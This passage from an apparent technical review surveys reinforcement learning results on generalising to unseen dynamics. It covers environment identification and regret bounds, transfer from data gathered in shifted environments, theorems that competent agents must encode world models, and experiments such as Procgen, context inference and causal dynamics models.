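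The strategy is to identify the environment and then commit to its best policy. The agent picks two candidate environments at random and finds the state and action where they differ most. It repeatedly takes that action in that state and records n next states. It then multiplies the probabilities of these outcomes under each candidate and discards the candidate with the smaller product. After M − 1 comparisons, one candidate is left. On rubber and ice, a single gentle push from cell 0 can identify the surface, because the robot never reaches cell 2 on rubber and never stays in cell 0 on ice.

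The regret is of order

H·M²·log K / σ⁴

with some further logarithmic factors. One factor of M comes from the number of comparisons. The other comes from getting to the right place, since an agent that doesn't know its environment doesn't know the route either. It tries the best route for each candidate in turn, for two episodes each. Mutti and Tamar assume that in every environment some policy reaches any given state within H/2 steps on average, so the correct route succeeds at least half the time. Each observation then takes at most 2M episodes on average, and the whole identification takes 2M(M − 1)n. If one route works in every environment, as it does for a push from the starting cell, the second factor of M disappears.

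The fourth power of σ is avoidable. A standard bound on likelihood comparisons shows that n = 8 ln(MK)/σ² observations keep the chance of a wrong elimination below 1/(MK) in each comparison. With M = 10 environments, K = 1 million episodes and σ = 1, n is about 129 and identification takes at most about 23,000 episodes, or 2% of the total. With σ = 0.1, that limit rises to 2.3 million episodes, more than the million available.

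Mutti and Tamar also prove a lower bound of order H·M·log K / σ. Their proof uses environments with two corridors of doors. In the left corridor, all doors lead to the reward with almost the same probability, and the best door differs from one environment to another. The doors on the right are slightly worse, but their probabilities differ enough to reveal the environment. A robot that stays on the left loses little per episode but learns too slowly, so it does better by sometimes visiting the right corridor.

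The theorem requires K to stay below a fixed constant, so it is only weak evidence that regret must keep growing with log K. The evidence that regret depends on M is stronger. In the button problem, a robot that can keep trying presses an average of 4.5 wrong buttons when there are ten buttons, and about 500 when there are 1,000.

Chen and colleagues bounded the loss of a different policy, the one with memory that has the highest average value over the simulated environments. Engineers approximate this policy when they train on randomised simulators. Its exact behaviour is unknown, but its average loss cannot exceed that of identify-then-commit. In the worst case, all of the loss falls in one of the M environments, where it is M times the average. Their bound therefore grows with M³, but still only with a power of the logarithm of the run's length.

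### Families that are easier to search

With a million simulated environments, even a regret bound linear in M would be useless. Mutti and Tamar describe three kinds of structure that allow a faster search, each of which replaces M² in the regret bound with a smaller number.

| Structure | Example | What replaces M² | With 1,000 environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation only | Any distinct environments | M² | 1,000,000 |
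| Clusters | Film viewers grouped by favourite genre | (number of clusters)² + (size of the largest)² | 2,225 for 25 clusters of 40 |
| Tree | Rooms with or without a window on the right | Number of successive splits | 14 if each split leaves at most 60% |
| Revealing policies | Lighting a torch before crossing dark terrain | Number of such policies | 5 if five are enough |

A recommendation system can use clusters by first identifying which genre a viewer likes and then which films within that genre. This works if each cluster has some state and action where all its members differ from all non-members by at least σ. The number of clusters times the size of the largest is at least M, so the sum of the squares of these two numbers is at least 2M. Clusters can therefore reduce a quadratic dependence on M to a linear one at best.

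The tree does better because each observation point divides the remaining candidates into two groups. The tree also requires a route to each point that works whichever candidate is the true one. With revealing policies, the agent runs a few fixed policies that together visit all the informative places, then makes all its comparisons from the recorded data. These policies have to come from training. Mutti and Tamar sketch a way to find them during the test instead, but one step requires solving a type of planning problem that is intractable in general.

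For infinite families, Chen and colleagues instead assume that the simulator has some probability of producing an environment close to the real one, and that values change smoothly between close environments. The inverse of that probability then replaces M, and regret grows with the square root of the length of the run. They leave open whether any infinite family allows regret of order log K.

### Small differences are cheap to ignore and slow to detect

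Because every environment lies within λ of the shared model, σ cannot exceed 2λ. If λ is small, the shared model works well, but the agent needs many observations to tell the environments apart. If σ is large, the agent can identify its environment quickly, but a shared model may work poorly until it does.

The slippery platform shows both effects. Its two environments swap the better and worse nudge, and with a horizon of 10 and λ = 0.01 the worse nudge scores 0.35 less per episode than the better one. A robot that chooses by coin toss loses half of that per episode on average, however many episodes it plays. But each landing gives the robot some evidence of which environment it is in. When it slides off, it lands on the charger 55% of the time after the better nudge and 45% after the worse one. The robot can keep a tally of which environment its landings favour and choose the better nudge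 for the one that is ahead, tossing a coin when the tally is even.

The tally is a random walk with a slight drift towards the correct answer. On average, it points the wrong way for a total of 1/(200λ²) landings, which is 50 here. The robot sees a landing in about 61% of episodes, so it chooses the wrong nudge in about 82 episodes and loses about 28 in total, even if it plays forever. Each wrong choice costs an amount proportional to λ, and the number of wrong choices is proportional to 1/λ², so the total is proportional to 1/λ. Over 1,000 episodes, the results are:

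| λ | σ | Regret with coin tosses | Regret with the tally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1,743 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 174 | 28 |
| 0.005 | 0.01 | 87 | 37 |
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 17 | 15 |

The largest gap is by far the worst without learning but the easiest with it, because a single landing reveals the environment. At the smallest gap, 1,000 episodes are too few to learn much, but the possible regret is also small. A gap of about 0.005 is hardest for the learner. If the robot plays four times as many episodes, the hardest gap is half as large and the regret at that gap doubles. This is the √K growth that appears in the bounds without separation. Chen and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same kind, in which the loss over one long run grows with the square root of its length.

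A large λ doesn't guarantee quick identification, however. If friction can take any value between rubber and ice, λ is at least 0.9, but σ is zero because some floors are almost identical. The robot then doesn't need to find its exact floor, since by the simulation lemma, planning for a floor at an L1 distance of 0.001 from the true one loses at most 0.045 over ten steps. Separation can also occur in a place that the robot must give up reward to visit, or one that is irrelevant to the reward. Identifying the environment may then lose more reward than it gains.

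### Old data from a slightly different environment

Mutti and Tamar assume that the test environment is one the agent already knows. In practice, the agent may have only records from a similar environment, such as an imperfect simulator or a factory before its layout changed. In *Hybrid Transfer Reinforcement Learning*, Qu, Shi and colleagues (2024) prove that in the worst case the agent still needs on the order of H³SA/ε² samples from the new environment to come within ε of the best policy, the same order as if it had no records.

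This holds even when the shift is small. For a horizon of 10 and ε = 0.01, an L1 distance of about 0.01 between the old and new dynamics is enough. By the simulation lemma, a robot that plans with the old dynamics then loses at most 0.43 out of a possible 10, so the records provide a good first policy. But they do not help the robot improve that policy to within 0.01 of the best, because the hardest new environments differ from the old one by just enough to matter at that accuracy.

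Qu and colleagues recover some of the benefit by assuming a minimum size for any change. At every state and action, the new dynamics must either equal the old ones or differ from them by at least a known σ. This is stronger than ordinary separation, which requires a difference at only one state and action. Their algorithm, HySRL, first explores the new environment without regard to reward until it can tell which state-action pairs have changed. It then reuses the old data for all other pairs and concentrates on the changed ones. If B pairs have changed, and the agent can reach every pair with probability at least p, the number of new samples is of order

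H³B/ε² + H²S²A/(pσ)²

The second term, the number of samples needed to find the changes, does not depend on ε. When the required accuracy is high enough for the first term to dominate, the fraction of samples saved is roughly the fraction of pairs that have not changed. If 5% have changed, the agent needs about a twentieth of the samples it would need to learn from scratch. When pσ is so small that the search would not reduce the total number of samples, HySRL ignores the old data and learns from scratch.

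The researchers tested HySRL on a grid of 16 cells, where three cells in the new environment trap the agent. It found the best policy after about a million new samples, fewer than a strong algorithm needed when learning from scratch. HySRL also had 100,000 recorded episodes of 20 steps each, or two million samples, so it needed less new data but not less data overall. It still did better than the other algorithm when given a minimum shift larger than the true one.

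Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Algorithmic Framework for Hybrid Reinforcement Learning in Tabular MDPs*, object that real changes are often gradual, with no minimum size, and that an agent may be unable to reach every changed part of its environment safely. They require an upper limit ν on the shift instead. Their algorithm for minimising regret, MIN-UCB-VI, computes two optimistic estimates of each action's value. One uses only new data, and the other also uses the old data and adds a margin for the possible shift. Both are likely to be at least as high as the true value, so the algorithm can safely use the lower one. When the old data are plentiful and ν is small, the second estimate is lower and the agent wastes less time on bad actions. The agent uses the estimate from new data alone if ν is large.

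Their bounds are consistent with the result of Qu and colleagues. Old data can quickly reduce the loss to the order of νH², but below that level the guarantee that holds for all environments relies on new data. In some environments, old data can help further by ruling out clearly bad actions. For an action worse than the best by Δ, old data lowers the upper bound on regret only when the shift ν is below about Δ/H³, which is 0.0005 for H = 10 and Δ = 0.5. The lower bound allows for a reduction at shifts up to about Δ/H², or 0.005, so the true limit may be less strict.

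Some knowledge of the shift is necessary. Wu and colleagues cite a proof that, in single-step problems, no algorithm can be sure to gain from biased old data without prior information about the bias. This is a problem for systematic generalisation, because ν plays much the same role as λ, and an agent cannot establish from its training environments that λ is small.

### Few differences, or shared features

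Another way to limit the shift is to restrict the number of differences instead of their size. In *Transition Transfer Q-Learning for Composite Markov Decision Processes*, Chai, Chen and Yang (2025) give the example of a car whose physics and road rules stay the same while weather and traffic vary. They describe the dynamics with a large matrix that links features of the current state and action to features of the next state. The matrix is the sum of a *low-rank* part, in which every row is a mixture of a few basic rows, and a *sparse* part, in which most entries are zero. The old and new environments have the same low-rank part, and their sparse parts differ in only e entries.

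The agent estimates both parts from the old environment, then uses its experience in the new one to correct the entries that differ. Given enough old data, its regret is of order √(eH⁵K), up to logarithmic factors, however large the matrix is. A few entries can differ greatly without affecting this rate. If a rubber floor gets one patch of ice, λ may be nearly as large as for a floor made entirely of ice, but the agent has much less to relearn.

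This result requires a large amount of old data and some strong assumptions. In its simplest form, it needs on the order of K² old episodes for K new ones, so 1,000 new episodes would require about a million old ones, ignoring constants. The agent must know the features and a limit on e. The low-rank part must also spread its information over many entries, or the agent could not distinguish it from the sparse part.

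In other cases the environments share only a way of describing states or actions. A film recommendation system might represent thousands of films by a few genres, which remain useful for a new audience. *The Limits of Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Latent Low-rank Structure* (Sam, Chen and Yu, 2024) studies agents that learn such features from several source environments. With enough source data, the order of the regret with the new audience no longer depends on the number of films.

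The amount of source data needed depends on a coefficient α, which measures how strongly the agent must weight the source features to reproduce those of the new environment. Suppose two source environments each reveal one direction in feature space, the two directions are 0.57 degrees apart, and the new environment depends on the direction at right angles to the first. The agent can construct that direction by subtracting one source direction from the other and multiplying the result by about 100, but this also multiplies the errors in its estimates by the same factor.

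Sam and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable. They construct two problems that require orthogonal features in the new environments, but that an agent cannot tell apart with fewer than about α² source samples. If the agent picks the wrong features, its regret grows in proportion to K, and it would have done better to learn from scratch. With α = 100, it needs on the order of 10,000 source samples before transfer is worth attempting. As with the diversity assumption of Mutti and colleagues, adding training environments of the same kind helps much less than adding different ones. The source phase also needs a sampling oracle, because an earlier proof shows that without one, the learned features may not support a near-optimal policy in the new environment.

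## Proofs that agents which generalise must have learned a model

So far the question has been how well an agent can act once it has a model, or data from which to build one. The converse question is whether an agent that succeeds at many tasks must have learned a model, even if nobody designed it to. People often cite the "good regulator theorem", published by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby in 1970, as proof that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) object that the theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, the best regulator acts deterministically, so even a regulator that does the same thing in every state would count as a "model". They prove a more demanding result.

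### Reading probabilities off an agent's choices

Their theorem concerns a single environment with finitely many states, at least two actions and transition probabilities that never change. The agent observes the state and can get from any state to any other. Instead of a reward function, it receives goals, such as eventually reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher in the next step. A goal can be a sequence of many sub-goals, and the number of sub-goals is its *depth*. It can also offer alternatives joined by "or". The agent counts as competent if, for every goal up to a given depth, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. With δ = 0.2, it must succeed at least 40% of the time at a goal that a perfect agent would achieve 50% of the time.

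The proof recovers the transition probabilities by offering the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose the robot is on rubber and can always get back to cell 0, and someone wants to know the probability p that a gentle push from there leads to cell 1. The robot's goal is to make ten such pushes after an opening push that serves only as a signal. If the opening push is gentle, the robot succeeds if at most k of the ten attempts end in cell 1. If it is hard, the robot succeeds if more than k do. Since p is 0.9, the chances are:

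| k | At most k of 10 | More than k of 10 | Better opening push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.07 | 0.93 | Hard |
| 8 | 0.26 | 0.74 | Hard |
| 9 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Gentle |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | Gentle |

An optimal robot switches from hard to gentle at k = 9, so the estimate of p is 9/10. On ice, where the same push reaches cell 1 with probability 0.1, it would switch at k = 1. An observer who knows nothing about the floor can therefore work out the probability from the robot's opening pushes alone, and repeat the procedure for every state, action and next state.

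Ten attempts give only a coarse estimate. The robot would switch at 9 for any p between about 0.84 and 0.93, and it would treat a p below about 0.07 as if it were zero. An imperfect robot adds further error. With δ = 0.5 it may still choose the hard push at k = 9, because 0.35 is more than half of 0.65, and the estimate would then be 1. In general, after n attempts the estimate p̂ satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( p(1−p) / (n(1−δ)) )

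A goal with n attempts has a depth of 2n + 1. For the robot with δ = 0.5, the bound is 0.13 for ten attempts and 0.013 for 1,000. For nearly optimal agents, the error shrinks faster, roughly in proportion to 1/n. Even an agent that often fails must have learned the probabilities precisely if it maintains the same δ at much greater depths.

The theorem assumes competence at all goals up to the given depth, but the proof uses only about n of them for each transition. Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free" route to general competence, since learning to pursue such goals requires at least as much information as learning the dynamics. This conclusion fits the amount of exploration needed without a reward, which grows with S²A, the number of transition probabilities. The theorem is also consistent with value equivalence, where a wrong model can be good enough for one reward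 function, because it requires competence at many goals.

### What the experiment recovered

Richens and colleagues tested the idea in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount. The researchers used a simpler version of the procedure, which asks the agent to choose between a run of successes and a run of failures. The average error in the recovered probabilities was:

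| Maximum goal depth | 500 steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The procedure still worked, and the error fell as the agents became competent at deeper goals.

Increasing the depth from 100 to 600 made almost no difference, probably because the remaining error came from the agents' own knowledge. With 100 combinations of state and action, 10,000 steps provide about 100 observations of each, so the typical sampling error for a probability of 0.2 is about 0.03. The experiment shows that an observer can recover an agent's model from its choices alone. But these agents were built to learn a model and plan with it, so the experiment does not test whether agents trained without a model acquire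 one.

### Agents with only immediate goals

The theorem does not apply to an agent whose goals always concern the very next state. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect performance at such goals puts no limits on any transition probability. They argue that every choice is optimal in an environment where all actions have the same effects. The agent's behaviour is therefore always compatible with such an environment, whose transition probabilities can take any value.

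This assumes that the observer knows nothing about the environment beforehand. If the observer already knows that the floor is either rubber or ice, asking the robot to reach cell 2 in one step shows which it is, since the best push is hard on rubber and gentle on ice. One-step choices can reveal which action is more likely to work, but not how much more likely.

### Randomised agents and hidden states

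The 2025 theorem allows a random environment but requires a deterministic agent. An agent that tosses a coin between the two bets always has at least half of the best possible chance of success, yet its choices reveal nothing about the environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) therefore requires δ to be below 1/2 for agents that randomise. The observer looks for the point where the agent starts to favour the other bet, and the error still shrinks with the square root of the number of attempts. For the robot with 1,000 attempts, allowing randomisation raises the error bound from 0.011 to 0.015 when δ is 0.2, and from 0.013 to 0.030 when δ is 0.49.

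Cifuentes also proves that the result holds when the agent cannot see the state properly, or at all. For example, a robot without sensors can make its opening push and then push at random, and it will eventually make ten gentle pushes from cell 0 without knowing it. Its only real decision is which bet to take. The proof works because the goals refer to true states and set no time limit. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, a robot to which all cells looked alike could be optimal without knowing any of the probabilities.

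*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes a limit on the agent's average shortfall over the test goals, rather than competence at every goal. This assumption is more realistic but gives a weaker guarantee. With one choice of constants, the average error is at most about 1.7/√n plus 1.5 times the average shortfall, so an average shortfall of 4% adds 0.06 to the bound, however deep the goals are. For hidden states, Nayebi proves that the agent's memory must distinguish histories that call for clearly different predictions in the tests. The proof does not try to recover the transition probabilities, because different hidden dynamics can produce identical observations.

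### Objections to the theorems

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, argue that no realistic agent is competent in the required sense. They prove that for any δ below 1, a suboptimal deterministic agent without memory will break the bound at some goal depth. Small flaws can compound. For example, an agent with 99% of the best possible chance of achieving one sub-goal has only 37% of the best possible chance when a goal repeats that sub-goal 100 times. The theorem still holds separately for each depth, but this result undermines the idea of making the model arbitrarily accurate by fixing δ and increasing the depth. The experiment with agents that failed some goals completely partly answers this objection.

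Lu and colleagues instead certify individual transitions. The agent answers bets about one transition, and the procedure checks whether its answers agree with the true probability. In their example at a depth of 100, a certified estimate is within 0.67 percentage points of the truth, compared with 5.31 for the general bound of Richens and colleagues. The certifier has to know the true probability, or a good estimate of it, so the method can audit an agent but cannot discover unknown dynamics. In a maze with 625 states, an agent with an incomplete model reliably fetched a key and opened a door when both stood at certified transitions, but often went round in circles when its targets were at uncertified ones. They also prove that where an agent performs badly, its behaviour can fit a false model, so an observer cannot tell whether the agent has wrong beliefs or plans badly.

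The test goals are also close to direct questions about probabilities. After the opening action, the agent only has to keep returning to one state and repeating one action. An agent that is good at delivering parcels may not be good at this. Richens and colleagues expect that many other sets of simple tasks would also work, and Cifuentes confirms this for choices between a run of successes and a run of failures. But both sets test the probabilities one at a time. Nayebi points out that no theorem of this type can prove that an agent must make distinctions that its goals never test.

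The theorem also does not show that the agent uses a model. A robot could store a table that lists the right opening push for each k. The table encodes p, because p can be calculated from the switching point, but the robot never predicts a next state. Richens and colleagues accept this and claim only that the policy encodes a model. Part of the dispute is over the term "world model". In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) observes that the term is still ambiguous and can include policies that contain a world model implicitly.

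Evidence that an agent uses a learned model has to come from inside the agent. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) describes a network trained to predict legal moves in Othello. When researchers altered its internal representation of the board, its predictions changed to match the altered position. This shows that the network uses a representation of the current state, but not that it plans with a model of the dynamics.

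### When the environment itself changes

The 2025 theorem covers new goals in a fixed environment, which is only half of systematic generalisation. The earlier theorem of Richens and Everitt keeps the objective fixed and changes the environment through *interventions*, which set a variable to a chosen value or alter it by a fixed rule, or through random mixtures of these. The agent is told which intervention has taken place and must choose well without practising in the changed environment.

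For example, suppose a doctor must decide whether to isolate patients without examining them, and a correct decision is worth 1. On a ward where everyone has been vaccinated, each patient has an unknown probability q of being infected. A second intervention then infects each patient with probability m, so the total probability of infection is m + (1−m)q. Isolation becomes the best decision when this total reaches 1/2. If a perfect doctor switches to isolation at m = 0.375, then q must be 0.2. If the doctor switches at a lower m on an unvaccinated ward, vaccination reduces infection. If a drug that lowers everyone's temperature doesn't change the switching point, fever is not a cause of infection.

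Richens and Everitt prove that optimal decisions under all such mixtures determine the causal graph over every variable that influences the outcome, along with its probabilities. The result holds for almost all probability values, with exceptions where effects cancel exactly. If the agent is slightly suboptimal, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to the shortfall, and weak arrows may be missing from the recovered graph. They also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough for approximately optimal decisions.

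Adapting to new environments can require more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an old one. Richens and colleagues give the example of a state in which one feature causes another within a single time step. The transition probabilities generally do not reveal which feature is the cause. An agent can pursue any goal in the original environment without knowing which feature is the cause, but it needs that knowledge to adapt when someone intervenes on one of them. This difficulty does not arise in the model of Mutti and colleagues, where every causal arrow runs from one time step to the next.

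The 2024 theorem has two limits. It covers only decisions that do not affect the environment, such as a diagnosis, which excludes ordinary MDPs. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ceriscioli and Mohan extended it to sequential decisions in 2025. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows what has changed. Richens and Everitt reply that adapting to an unknown change is harder, so it requires all the knowledge that adapting to a known change does. That is correct, but often no agent can adapt to an unknown change. For example, a doctor who isn't told m and cannot examine anyone has no way of knowing when to switch.

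### One agent in many unlabelled environments

The bets of the 2025 theorem also show what happens when the agent does not know its environment. The opening push comes before the robot has observed anything, so it must be the same on every floor. If the robot is competent on two floors, the same switching point has to give a good estimate of both probabilities, p₁ and p₂. Applying the error bound to each gives

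|p₁ − p₂| ≤ 1/√(n(1−δ))

With 100 attempts and δ = 0.2, the probabilities can differ by at most 0.11. They differ by 0.8 between rubber and ice, so no robot can be competent on both. These goals count past outcomes and have no time limit, so they are not reward functions of the kind Mutti and colleagues allow. But like the slippery platform, they suggest a converse of the guarantee for a small λ: an agent can succeed without practice at sufficiently varied goals only if the environments are nearly identical.

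This limit does not apply to agents that can gather evidence before they commit to an action, but those agents need memory. Yamin and colleagues study agents that must infer from experience which of a family of environments they are in. They prove that if two environments require different actions in the same state, and every nearly optimal policy passes through that state, a nearly optimal agent's memory on reaching it must differ between the two environments. If the agent always reaches the state and loses at most a tenth of what it would lose by taking a wrong action, ignoring discounting, the total variation distance between the two distributions over memory contents is at least 0.8.

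They tested this in a maze where a corridor leads to a fork. The agent has to reach the upper or the lower end, and in half of the environments the "up" and "down" actions are swapped. The best agent with memory, which saw its last few states and actions, reached the correct end 88% of the time. Two recurrent networks did so 75% and 78% of the time. An agent without memory succeeded only 19% of the time, worse than the 50% expected from guessing, because it often hesitated at the fork until time ran out.

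The researchers then trained a simple classifier to tell from each agent's internal state whether the actions were swapped. On the first visit to the fork, the classifier did no better than chance for any agent. On later visits it was right at least 97% of the time for the agents with memory and 50% of the time for the one without. The theorem measures an agent against one that knows its environment. On the first visit, nothing in the corridor has revealed whether the actions are swapped, so no agent in this maze can come close enough to that standard for the theorem to apply. The experiment still shows that successful agents remember whether the actions are swapped once they have seen it.

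Distinguishing environments requires less than modelling them. Yamin and colleagues prove that the transition probabilities can be decoded from the agent's memory, but only under the further assumption that the memory is enough to predict the values of a set of probe goals. These values are averages over the next state, so this is close to assuming a model from the start. In the maze, a decoder that read the memory of one recurrent network mispredicted the next state at the fork 17% of the time, compared with 46% for always guessing the most common outcome. For the other network, the figures were 28% and 48%.

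How much an agent must remember depends on the rewards it might be given. A robot rewarded only for its battery charge never needs to remember whether it is on carpet or tiles, but one that could be given any reward function sometimes does.

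## Experiments on unseen dynamics

Most theorems about generalisation concern worst cases or agents that already know a lot. Experiments with neural networks show how many training environments an agent needs in practice and which changes cause it to fail.

### The number of training levels

The best-known measurements come from the Procgen games. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels of each of the 16 games and tested them on new levels. Every agent trained for 200 million steps. In almost every game, agents trained on few levels did much better on those levels than on new ones. Agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap.

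The same researchers also trained agents on levels in a fixed order. The agents became competent at the first several levels in most games, but testing them with the levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about levels in general. A good training score is therefore weak evidence of generalisation.

Agents still perform worse in environments they haven't trained on. In *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026), agents trained on 200 levels score about 0.9 on those levels, close to the maximum. For one type of network, the score on new levels is about 0.3 lower, and higher-resolution images reduce the difference to 0.23. Planning can reduce the number of environments an agent needs to train on. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that an agent without a model matched a planning agent on unseen tasks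 only when the agent without a model trained on a different task in every episode.

Keshari (2026) points out in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* that researchers rarely compare these scores with random play. Keshari trained agents on 200 levels of each of eight games, and on new levels they were clearly better than random play in only five. In Heist, they averaged 2.88 on new levels, while random play averaged 3.15. Longer training raised their score on the training levels to 6.94 but did not improve it on new ones. In Miner, the score depended on how agents chose their actions. They scored 5.93 when they sampled actions from their learned probabilities and 0.60 when they always took the most probable action, compared with 1.17 for random play. Most of these agents trained for 8 million steps, about a third of what Cobbe and colleagues recommend for easy levels, so better-trained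 agents might do better in some games.

Procgen tests only part of systematic generalisation. A new level changes the layout, the appearance and the position of objects, but the rules of the game largely stay the same. Testing new dynamics requires changing something like gravity or friction.

### Extending a single environment

If the dynamics change smoothly with friction, an agent can estimate what would happen on a slightly different floor without visiting it. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* does this by *linearisation*, which replaces a curve with the straight line that touches it at one point. Suppose a push makes a robot slide 1/c metres on a floor with friction c, and the robot trains at c = 0.5, where it slides 2 metres. The slope of 1/c at that point is −4, so the estimated distance for other floors is 2 − 4(c − 0.5):

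| Friction | Estimated distance | True distance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 1.80 | 1.82 | 0.02 |
| 0.60 | 1.60 | 1.67 | 0.07 |
| 0.70 | 1.20 | 1.43 | 0.23 |

Each time the change in friction doubles, the error roughly quadruples. The *context-enhanced Bellman equation* is the usual equation for the value of states and actions, with linearised transitions and rewards in place of the true ones. When outcomes are deterministic, the agent can solve it approximately by training on edited records. It takes a recorded step, shifts the next state and the reward by the estimated effect of a small change in context, and labels the step with the new context.

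This requires more knowledge than Definition 1 allows. The agent must know how the next state and the reward depend on the context, for instance from the equations of motion, and it observes the context during the test. For example, a robot trained on a rubber floor must be told how slippery the new floor is.

The paper proves that, under smoothness conditions, the error in a policy's estimated value grows at most with the square of the distance between the training context and the new one. If an agent plans with the training environment's dynamics instead, the gap λ generally grows in proportion to that distance, and the agent's possible loss grows in proportion to λ. The correction therefore removes most of the error for small changes in context.

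The researchers tested this on a grid of five rows and six columns, where an agent has to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. The context c is the agent's probability of slipping at each step, which was 0.1 in training. They computed the exact and approximate values for 100 other slip probabilities. Near the training value, the error grew roughly as the square of the distance from it, as the theorem predicts.

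This experiment comes closest, of those described here, to a test of the λ theory, because it plots the error in value against a measured distance between environments. But it tests only the linearised rewards, not the linearised dynamics. When the agent slips with probability c, the transition probabilities are already linear in c, so the approximation reproduces them exactly and all of the error comes from the rewards, which the researchers made nonlinear in c. The experiment also measures errors in predicted value, whereas the λ theory bounds the reward an agent loses by acting on wrong predictions.

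Tests with neural networks compared training on the edited records with ordinary training in one context and with *domain randomisation*, which collects real data from nearby contexts. The researchers trained ten policies with each method. On a pendulum with varying gravity and a varying goal, the edited records and domain randomisation both consistently outperformed ordinary training. On a simulated cheetah, both kept performance close to the training level for target speeds between 0 and 2, but ordinary training did best above 2.6. The reward depended on the context in all these tests, and for the cheetah only the target speed changed, so the tests do not measure how well the method handles new dynamics when the reward stays fixed.

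### Inferring gravity from recent movements

Dynamics-aligned latent imagination, a method by Röder and colleagues, does not require the agent to observe the context. It extends DreamerV3, which trains a policy on episodes simulated by a *world model*, a learned network that predicts what will follow from the agent's actions. The method adds an encoder that turns recent observations and actions into a short list of numbers. Training adjusts the encoder so that these numbers help predict the next observation. Since gravity affects how a ball moves, the numbers come to carry information about gravity.

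The researchers tested the method on two simulated tasks and kept the reward function fixed. In the first, the agent swings a ball on a string into a cup. During training, gravity ranged from 4.9 to 14.7 and the string's length from 0.15 to 0.45. The extrapolation tests used values outside these ranges, including gravity as low as 0.98 and as high as 19.6. In the second, a two-legged walker faced the same changes in gravity, and the strength of its motors also varied. They trained each method ten times.

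Tests of *interpolation* used new values within the training ranges. All methods scored between 0.92 and 0.95 out of 1 on the ball task and between 0.94 and 0.97 on the walker. This includes DreamerV3 with domain randomisation alone, so inferring the context made little difference within the training ranges. Beyond them, the scores were:

| Test | Domain randomisation only | Inferred context | Best model with the true context |
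|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, both values outside the range, from measurements | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Ball, both values outside the range, from images | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Ball, one value outside the range, from measurements | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Walker, outside the range, from measurements | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

The largest relative gain was 96%, on the ball task from images, but the score was still only 0.27. The walker's scores fell much less, probably because its new motor strengths were less extreme. In several tests, a model that received the true gravity and string length did worse than one that inferred them. Röder and colleagues suggest that the model given the true values overfitted to those used in training. When the walker learned from images, however, a model with the true context did best, at 0.78 compared with 0.76.

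Röder and colleagues tried two versions of the encoder. One did better on the ball and the other on the walker, and the table shows only the better version's results for each task. An engineer who had to choose a version before seeing any test results might see a smaller benefit from the method.

They also examined what the encoder had learned. Changing one of its eight numbers made the world model predict the swing of a ball on a shorter string under stronger gravity, so the encoder had combined string length and gravity in one number. This is understandable because both changes make a pendulum swing faster, but an encoder that cannot separate them may fail when one speeds up the swing and the other slows it down.

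High scores from domain randomisation alone also suggest that one general policy works well across the training range, so such a test is a poor measure of whether an agent can identify its environment. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) introduces tasks in which the effects of actions can reverse, as with the cart with crossed steering cables. Its agents train in 20 contexts, and the tests use 20 contexts inside the training range and 20 outside it.

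### Learning which mechanisms stay fixed

A world model can also learn a separate mechanism for each part of the state and identify which ones change. In *Variational Causal Dynamics*, Lei, Schölkopf and Posner (2022) tried this on four simulated particles that attract or repel one another, with an outside force pushing one of them. The training data included 2,000 recorded trajectories each from the original system and five altered versions, for example with a heavier particle or a stronger spring.

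Their model predicts each variable only from its parents in a learned causal graph. For each variable and each environment, a learned switch selects either the shared mechanism or a separate one for that environment. Training penalises arrows in the graph and separate mechanisms, so the model shares mechanisms as much as it can. The shared model of Mutti and colleagues instead averages the environments' probabilities, even for mechanisms that change.

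Lei and colleagues compared their model with two alternatives. One pooled the data from all six environments and learned only their average dynamics, so it predicted each environment less accurately. The other used a separate model for each environment. When the inputs were mixtures of the particles' positions, the model with switches predicted as accurately as the separate models, and with images it predicted more accurately than both alternatives.

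They then restricted one particle's movement in a way that did not occur in training and let each model learn from a few trajectories. The model with switches predicted much better than the others when data were scarce. When the inputs were mixtures of positions, that model needed only one trajectory to identify the one variable whose mechanism had changed. But the experiment isn't zero-shot, and it measures only prediction error, because the particles had no task or reward.

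*Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* covers the opposite case, where all the relevant mechanisms stay fixed and only the observations or irrelevant variables change. Its simplest method starts with the reward and looks for variables that predict it in the same way in every training environment. It then looks for variables that predict those variables, and continues until it finds no more. A simulation with three training environments included one variable that had no effect on the others. The method discarded that variable, so its predictions stayed accurate when the researchers set the variable to new values. A standard regression gave the variable some weight, so the regression's error could grow without limit.

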